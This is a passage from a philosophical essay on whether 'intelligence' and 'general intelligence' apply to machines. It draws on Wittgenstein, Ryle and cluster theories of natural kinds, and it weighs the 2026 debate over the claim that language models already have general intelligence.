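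The third choice matters even more, because only the transcendental reading could make the connection between abilities necessary. If forms of life are instead a subject for research, anthropologists and psychologists have to find out which abilities go together, and the answer may vary from place to place. Williams rejects the transcendental reading as foreign to Wittgenstein, who did not want metaphysical solutions. Even if she is wrong, the conditions that make meaning possible would not have to include every particular capacity; meaning might require some planning, for example, but not the ability to plan a month ahead.

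Boncompagni's own view is that Wittgenstein had no theory of forms of life and used the phrase as a reminder to look at the wider activities around what people say. Williams objects that such a reminder can't explain how our animal nature and our culture fit together, which she takes to be the main problem. Her own answer begins with bodies and techniques such as measuring. A metre rule has to be rigid, and people have to be able to hold it, line it up with an object and read it. Measuring is a cultural practice with purposes such as building and tailoring, but only creatures with certain physical abilities can take part in it. She concludes that in the most important sense there is one human form of life, since language affects every aspect of how people live.

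Boncompagni's modest reading fits how rarely Wittgenstein used the phrase. If it is right, Wittgenstein's remarks are good advice about method, which is to look at what each of two systems does with an ability over time before deciding that they have the same one. On that reading, we shouldn't expect the remarks to prove that capacities are interdependent.

### Could a machine take part?

In sections 359 and 360, Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think. He observes that the human body comes as close as anything could to being such a machine. An imagined objector then insists that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He says that we say only of a human being, and what is like one, that it thinks, and adds that we also say this of dolls and spirits.

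The passage allows opposite conclusions. "Machines can't think" may be a rule about how to use the word "think" rather than a claim about what anyone has observed, in which case no experiment could refute it. But if we say that things think when they are enough like people, a machine that was enough like a person would count as thinking.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as quoted by Sunday Grève, wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* that AI would require formalising the human form of life, and that this might well be impossible. To formalise it here would mean stating it in rules that a computer could follow.

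Ryle's regress arises for a machine that follows written rules. A programmer might write one rule for greeting visitors and another for staying quiet at a funeral, but the machine would also have to recognise which rule mattered when a visitor arrived during a funeral. A further rule for such cases would raise the same problem. People manage because they have skills they can't fully put into words.

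This is a serious objection to building intelligence out of written rules, but it is much weaker against machines that learn from examples. Ryle described a boy who learns chess by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they reject, without ever hearing the rules. If a machine can learn a skill in a similar way, nobody has to formalise the skill first. Dreyfus could still say that examples are not enough, because people also learn by having bodies, needs and companions. That objection would rest on the machine's lack of these things rather than on the limits of rules.

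Others think only living things can have minds like ours. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that the primary function of consciousness is to keep an organism alive, through hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure, and that all higher mental functions depend on this. A machine has no life to maintain, so in his view it can't share our form of life.

Sunday Grève disagrees. He takes a form of life to be a pattern of activity that we first find in living things but that something else could also show. To support this, he imagines a history in which society has always contained roughly equal numbers of human beings and humanoid robots. The robots eat, sleep, grow up and have children. They differ from humans only in what is inside their heads, and nobody notices this difference for thousands of years.

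In that society, words such as "intelligent" and "sentient" would have developed as descriptions of both groups. When someone discovered the difference, neither group would have good reason to conclude that the other had never been intelligent. Similarly, if your best friend's head popped open at dinner to reveal wires, and your friend calmly began to explain, you probably wouldn't conclude that your friend had never been able to think. Sunday Grève points out that our own mental words also developed when people knew next to nothing about brains. He concludes that our concepts are the same as theirs in all relevant respects, so we would be wrong to deny that such a robot had a mind merely because it had no human brain.

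The argument is weakest where it assumes that what is inside a thing can't affect whether a word applies to it, just because the people who first used the word knew nothing about what was inside. People talked about gold for thousands of years without knowing its chemistry, and chemists were still right to exclude metals that only looked like it.

Unlike "gold", the word "clock" covers things as different as sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches, because they all tell the time. If Ryle is right, "intelligent" is more like "clock", since it describes how someone acts and would act. "In pain" may be more like "gold". If so, there would be a stronger case for calling the robot intelligent than for saying it has feelings, and Sunday Grève's argument, which covers both, would establish only its conclusion about intelligence.

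He also sets a very high standard. The robot must have counterparts of sweating, drunkenness and puberty, and human limits on memory and speed. A machine that far surpassed people would fail to be like-minded for that reason. He intends this, because he is asking whether a machine could have exactly the kind of mind that people typically have. So we can't use his argument to judge a machine that shares only part of human life.

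Language models are a case of this kind. They can do many of the things on Wittgenstein's list, including translating, making up stories and solving arithmetic problems. They can also discuss the day after tomorrow at length, which the dog waiting at the door can't do. But as far as anyone can tell, they aren't waiting for anybody, while the dog needs its master and is plainly excited when he comes home.

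A follower of Wittgenstein may say that neither the dog nor the language model can hope that the master will come the day after tomorrow. If so, that kind of hope requires both needs and talk. But needs and talk can exist separately, even though they always come together in human life, since the dog has needs without talk and the language model seems to have talk without needs.

### When science changes the words

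Some scientists will object that ordinary usage shouldn't limit research. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists were right to reclassify them. Perhaps psychologists will discover what intelligence really is and correct the way people use the word.

Wittgenstein allowed for such changes. In section 79 he remarks that scientists may tomorrow define a phenomenon by something they today only observe to accompany it. This is fine as long as they don't carry conclusions from one concept to the other without checking. If researchers define intelligence as the speed of learning new puzzles, a machine that learns puzzles quickly will be intelligent in their sense, but changing the definition doesn't show whether it also has good judgement.

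A more direct challenge to the first premise of the argument from circumstances is that behaviour may be only evidence of a mental capacity, as a rash is evidence of measles. The capacity itself would then be internal, and its surroundings would have nothing to do with what it is.

Wittgenstein distinguishes symptoms from criteria. A symptom is something that experience has shown to go with something else, as a falling barometer goes with rain. A criterion is part of what we mean by a word, as drops of water falling from the clouds are part of what we mean by "rain". He admits in section 354 that the line between the two shifts, which can make it look as though there were only symptoms. A critic can reasonably ask why we should think that behaviour is ever a criterion rather than a symptom.

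This question is difficult for sensations, since a person can be in pain and hide it perfectly, but it is easier for capacities. If a woman hits the target in all sorts of weather, at any distance, and can correct her own mistakes, it would be odd to call this mere evidence that she can shoot, because being able to shoot consists in being able to do these things. A paralysed person may be able to plan without being able to show it, but her ability is still an ability to work out how to reach a goal. So the objection has less force against Ryle's account of intelligence than against Wittgenstein's remarks on pain.

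A last objection is that the approach favours human beings. If only people and things like them can think, an octopus or a visitor from another planet might not count as thinking just because it is unlike us. Sunday Grève accepts part of this objection, agreeing with the philosopher John Haugeland that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence and that without it we would not know what we were talking about.

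But we can extend a concept we first applied to human beings to other creatures, just as people first measured length by the human foot and can now give a river's width in feet. How much a creature must resemble us also depends on the word we are applying. A fly's wriggling is enough to make us wonder whether it is in pain, but it gives us no evidence about whether the fly hopes. A creature very unlike us might know enough about where paths lead to find another way across a river, but promising to be at a sister's house by six requires clocks, sisters and a practice of keeping one's word.

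## Whether the concept is incoherent, misleading or only loose

People learned to use the word "intelligent" on one another, so it may fit a very different creature badly or only in part. Critics of general intelligence make at least five charges against the concept, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another:

- *It contradicts itself.* A critic would have to derive a contradiction from the definition. "The largest whole number" fails this way, because adding one always gives a larger number.
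- *It is vague.* There would have to be borderline cases that remain unclear even to someone who knows all the facts, as there are for "bald".
- *It picks out no natural kind.* The things it covers would have to share too little, beyond what the word means, for anyone to make discoveries about all of them. Gardeners know what a weed is, but botanists have no science of weeds.
- *Any measure of it is arbitrary.* Two equally reasonable measures would have to rank the same pair in opposite orders, with nothing to choose between them.
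- *Using it leads people astray.* People would have to make mistakes with the term that they would not make with another. "Shooting star" is clear enough, but it might lead a child to think that stars fall.

People often say "incoherent" when they mean something milder. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor calls human intelligence an incoherent concept, then explains that it is hard to define in the way "game" is. But a family-resemblance concept needn't contain a contradiction, and people can play games without defining the word. A definition that required an agent to outperform every other agent in every computable environment would describe something impossible, but few people mean that by "general".

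The concept of general intelligence is vague, as its defenders admit. Any single score for it also depends on how much weight each ability gets. This is a good reason to distrust close rankings, but not to doubt that a person is more general than a chess computer. The charges that the concept is incoherent or misleading need more discussion.

### Kinds as clusters of properties

On an older view, every natural kind has an essence, a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Gold fits this view, since every gold atom has 79 protons. But a blackbird that can't sing and has lost a wing is still a blackbird, so animal species fit the view badly.

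The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser test in the 1980s. A kind can be a group of properties that often occur together, either because having some of them makes the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism keeps them together. Blackbirds' song, colouring and nests go together because blackbirds breed with one another and share ancestors. Boyd called such a group a homeostatic property cluster, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters* recommends the idea for kinds that lack essences, such as species.

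De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, applies the idea of a homeostatic property cluster to medicine. In her account, what goes wrong inside the body is the mechanism that makes a disease's symptoms, test results, response to treatment and likely course go together. This is why a doctor who has seen only a patient's rash can predict the fever. A kind is useful because it supports inferences like this one, from observed properties to unobserved ones.

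In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Davide Serpico asks whether intelligence is a kind in this sense. The standard model in psychology and genetics treats intelligence as one heritable trait that everyone has to some degree, like height. Serpico points out that a single graded trait isn't a cluster. Low mood, for example, is one property in the cluster that makes up depression, and it would be odd to ask whether low mood is itself a kind. Similarly, a low IQ is only one of several criteria for diagnosing intellectual disability.

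Serpico also thinks the standard model encourages folk essentialism, the habit of explaining similarities among members of a group by a hidden nature they all share. He therefore considers a cluster account of intelligence, but he has doubts about that too, and concludes that we need not treat intelligence as a kind at all.

The evidence from test scores supports the cluster account somewhat more than his conclusion suggests. Human abilities tend to be correlated, and two of the explanations of *g*, that abilities strengthen one another and that they share executive processes, supply the two kinds of link Boyd allowed. If either is right, human intelligence is plausibly a cluster, though a looser one than measles, since brain damage can remove one ability and spare another.

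AI models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do, but largely for other reasons, such as more training data and larger networks. Because the causes differ, the correlations don't show that people and machines belong to the same kind. Knowing which abilities accompany a high score in people may not help us much in predicting what a machine with the same score can do.

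Even if intelligence is not a natural kind, that is a weak reason to stop using the word. Some philosophers have argued that psychologists should drop "emotion" and "concept" because they do not name natural kinds. But "weed" does not name one either, and gardeners still find it useful. "General intelligence" may likewise be useful to people who are not looking for a law that covers everything intelligent.

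### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 put the concept to the test. In it, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The four of them work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but rely mainly on clear examples, real and imaginary. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however fast it calculates. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

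1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. Having it means having enough breadth and depth of ability, and the clear cases show how much is enough. It doesn't take perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
3. We judge whether people have it by what they say and do, not by looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. By that standard, large language models have as much breadth and depth as people whom we readily credit with general intelligence.
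5. Nothing that language models lack is essential to general intelligence.
6. So language models have general intelligence.

Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in the university's account of the comment. The lowest is basic literacy and passable conversation. Another group at San Diego found in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues don't require the top tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people reach it.

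They use comparisons to defend the claim that nothing essential is missing. Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence doesn't require much movement. The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question, so an intelligent system needn't set its own goals. A chess player who took ten years to become a master can be as good as one who took a year, so slow learning doesn't matter either.

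Chen concludes only that language models have general intelligence in so far as individual people do. Even LeCun, who denies that people have it, could accept that. In another discussion among philosophers, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran says the important step is the assumption that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that Turing would have shared this assumption. Easwaran is not convinced, because Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer but hardly used the word "intelligence" in his famous paper on thinking machines.

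In the same discussion, Daniel Story notices that Chen and colleagues shift their definition: they begin with the tasks that humans can do, then dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but perhaps not enough. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that picking out objects in a cluttered room, grasping things with five fingers and responding to emotional cues all take intelligence. These tasks make up a large part of what people do all day.

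Will Conner objects to the examples. People would probably call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, but that doesn't show they would call it *generally* intelligent. If general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, an oracle doesn't have it. Hawking is a poor example of a mind without a body, since he had a body and used it, with a lot of technical help, to pursue his own goals.

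### Performance, flexibility and circular tests

In a short reply sent to *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking high scores for flexibility. They say "artificial general intelligence" originally meant competence that carries over to new situations, and that benchmarks are little evidence of this because companies can train a model on the test or on very similar material. Marcus published a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

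They also deny that similar behaviour shows similar abilities. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs that showed people from those that didn't, even when the pictures were new to them. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges did, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models tended to give a confident answer, while people tended to hold back.

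The comparison of news ratings is directly relevant to the argument because it describes a difference that would matter in use. Someone who knows only that the ratings agree would expect a model to hesitate where a person would, but it doesn't. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains depend on prices, laws and managers as well as on what the systems can do.

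Evidence about flexibility has also changed quickly. A month after the comment appeared, the best AI models could do almost nothing in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which was strong evidence for the critics. Since GPT-6 Astra's results in September, the same test gives them much less support. They were right to ask for tests of flexibility, but wrong to describe a question that such tests can settle as a "conceptual error".

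Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks it is circular to build and judge a system by the same test. Turing proposed conversation as a sign of thought, but engineers now design systems to produce that sign. Salvaggio suggests saying that a model behaves *as if* it knew the law, rather than that it knows the law.

The circularity is real when the training and the test are the same. If a teacher coaches a class on last year's paper and then sets it as the exam, the marks show very little. But a new paper fixes this, and the pupils may do well on that too. Salvaggio also accepts that "as if" makes little difference for writing code, which either runs or doesn't. It makes more difference for consoling a lonely person, where it matters whether anyone is there.

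Some of the critics think behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. In both philosophers' discussions, Tim Maudlin objects that a gigantic look-up table like Block's would not be intelligent. The objection refutes the claim that intelligence *is* good behaviour, but Chen and colleagues claim only that good behaviour is evidence of intelligence. A table of that size could never exist, so a real machine that behaves well must be doing something other than looking up its answers in one.

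Maudlin has a better argument about how strong that evidence is. A glance is usually enough to tell that the fruit in a grocer's shop was grown, but it would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Likewise, he says, we should ask for more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike answers than from a person. This counts against using the same standard for both, but not against accepting a machine that passes a stricter one. Maudlin also claims that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he has to show.

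In the *Nature* letter *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we needn't explain language models' answers by intelligence, because we know the models produce them by predicting the next piece of text. On this view, recognising artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain. But by that rule, no machine that its builders fully understood could be intelligent, whatever it did. "Predicting the next piece of text" also describes the model's task, not how the model performs it. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, says nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose.

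### Abilities that no clear case combines

Clear cases settle a new case easily when it resembles one of them in every way that might matter. A language model doesn't:

| | Answers questions in many fields | Sets its own goals | Learns from little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | yes | yes |
| Pocket calculator | no | no | no |
| Language model | yes | no | no |

Chen and colleagues accept that today's models don't form goals independently, and they don't deny that the models need far more data than children do. We could apply "general intelligence" by any of three rules. The first requires only the breadth in the first column, the second adds goals, and the third requires everything in the table. All three include the person and exclude the calculator, but only the first includes the language model. The cases of the person and the calculator therefore can't settle which rule is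 right, because people have all three features.

Chen and colleagues use imaginary cases to choose between competing criteria for general intelligence. If the Oracle of Delphi has general intelligence, the criteria that require goals are wrong. But an imaginary case can settle the matter only if people agree about it, and anyone who thinks goals are essential will say the oracle lacks general intelligence. Our reactions to the alien on the radio are also hard to interpret, since we probably imagine that it has a life and purposes when it is not transmitting.

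A contributor to the Leiter Reports discussion compares the problem to meeting aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say rock-staring can't be a game because it involves no choices, while others say it must be because the aliens do it for fun. The contributor thinks we would need new categories. Perhaps we would, but we could also ask why we want to know whether rock-staring is a game. For example, a hotel that charges extra for playing games would have to decide, and the sensible decision would depend on what the charge was for.

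The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) reaches a similar view of the comment. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related things, so that the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. That is right as far as it goes, but the senses need to be specified. A language model has general intelligence in the sense of doing well on questions from many fields, but not in the sense of choosing and pursuing its own goals across many situations.

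Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest terms for such cases. An intelligence is *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. It can be outwardly familiar, because it acts as we do, without being inwardly familiar, because it works differently. The models that rated news sources were familiar in the ratings they gave but less so in how they produced them.

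The distinction helps in judging bizarre mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition network completely mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice. One study found that such networks respond consistently to features of the picture that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that the network has no grasp of what it is labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which don't show that people lack general intelligence.

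Comparing an AI with a person is also difficult because the AI is harder to pick out. Another contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" is when we ask whether it is intelligent. It might be GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or everything the company's computers are doing. A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, so one of these candidates may be intelligent while another is not.

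### Whether the term misleads

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" has changed its meaning. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that OpenAI thought AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. He thinks people have confused generality with level of ability. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, says a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. These people may agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

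Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to researchers adopting a goal as if everyone agreed what it was. They call this the illusion of consensus, one of six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. They don't object to disputed concepts as such, and they cite privacy and fairness as concepts that benefit from dispute.

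Another, more specific trap they describe is generality debt. They list eight things that researchers have meant by "general", including doing many kinds of task, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. A system can be general in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose one system handles 50 kinds of task but fails when the wording changes, while another handles only five but copes with any wording. Each is more general than the other in one sense, and a laboratory that aims for "more generality" has put off deciding which sense it wants.

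Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more concerned with politics. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a profit of $100 billion as the test. In their view, the term makes a program that predicts words sound like a solution to homelessness or climate change, attracts public money, and helps justify limits on regulation. They think it also provides an excuse to neglect today's social problems.

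Hanna and Bender's examples show that people make extravagant promises in the name of AGI. To show that the *term* is to blame, they would need reason to think that the same people would have promised less under another name. But they say that "AI" used to inspire the same awe, until marketing dulled its effect. That suggests that if everyone gave up "AGI", people would soon make the same promises about something else. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more modest but stronger case, because a vague goal can waste a researcher's time whatever it is called.

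The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, argues against the idea of one general intelligence on different grounds. She thinks some cognitive capacities trade off against each other, above all exploring new possibilities and exploiting what one already knows. Suppose dinner at your usual restaurant is worth 7, and dinner at an untried one is equally likely to be worth 3 every time or 9 every time. With one night left in town, the usual place is better, because the new one is worth 6 on average. With ten nights left, eating at the usual place every night is worth 70. Trying the new place on the first night and then eating at the better of the two is worth 78 on average. Gopnik sees childhood as a long period of exploring, which adults make possible by looking after the children.

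If she is right, it is misleading to talk as if a mind could simply get more intelligent, with every capacity improving together. But a trade-off only limits how good one agent can be at two things at once; it doesn't limit how many things the agent can do. A decathlete doesn't throw as far as a specialist but is still a good all-round athlete. In the restaurant example, a visitor who knows how long she is staying can choose well in both cases. Human test scores also correlate positively, so any trade-offs between the tested abilities are too weak to cancel their tendency to go together.

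### Health, fitness and the proposed replacements

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health, because both words imply a judgement about what is desirable. The comparison also helps defenders of the concept of general intelligence. A doctor who says that a patient is much healthier than last year gives us useful information, even though health is vague, has no single natural measure, and may not be a natural kind even if individual diseases are. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether a marathon runner is fitter than a weightlifter, but both are fitter than someone who can't climb the stairs.

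Loose words like "health" are useful partly because people know when to switch to more specific ones. A doctor treats an infection or a blocked artery, not a lack of health. "General intelligence" is likewise more useful for summing up what a system can do than for deciding what to build next.

The critics' proposed replacements allow different statements about, for example, a language model that has passed a bar exam:

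| Wording | What one could say about the model |
|---|---|
| "As if" (Salvaggio) | It behaves as if it knew the law. |
| "Expertise" | It has acquired legal expertise. |
| "Strange intelligence" (Chilson and Schwitzgebel) | Its strengths and weaknesses differ from a lawyer's. |
| Specific goals (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | It does, or doesn't, draft leases that tenants can understand. |
| "General intelligence" | It will probably do well at many other kinds of task. |

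The word "expertise" comes from *Defining Intelligence*, which concludes that current evidence better supports calling the systems' results artificial achievement or expertise. The term separates what a system has learned from how well it could learn something else, as Chollet's definition does. "As if" avoids claims about how the model works, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has memorised old exam answers from one that can apply the law to a new case. Specific goals are most useful to anyone choosing a tool. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also offer supporting and benefiting human beings as a single goal for those who want one, but that is at least as open to dispute as AGI.

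Only "general intelligence" implies a prediction about tasks that nobody has tried yet. The prediction is usually right for a person who has passed a bar exam, because human abilities tend to be correlated. For a language model that has passed, it may be right or wrong, and the exam result alone is not enough to show which. Someone who dropped the term would still need another way to ask how far success at one kind of task carries over to others.
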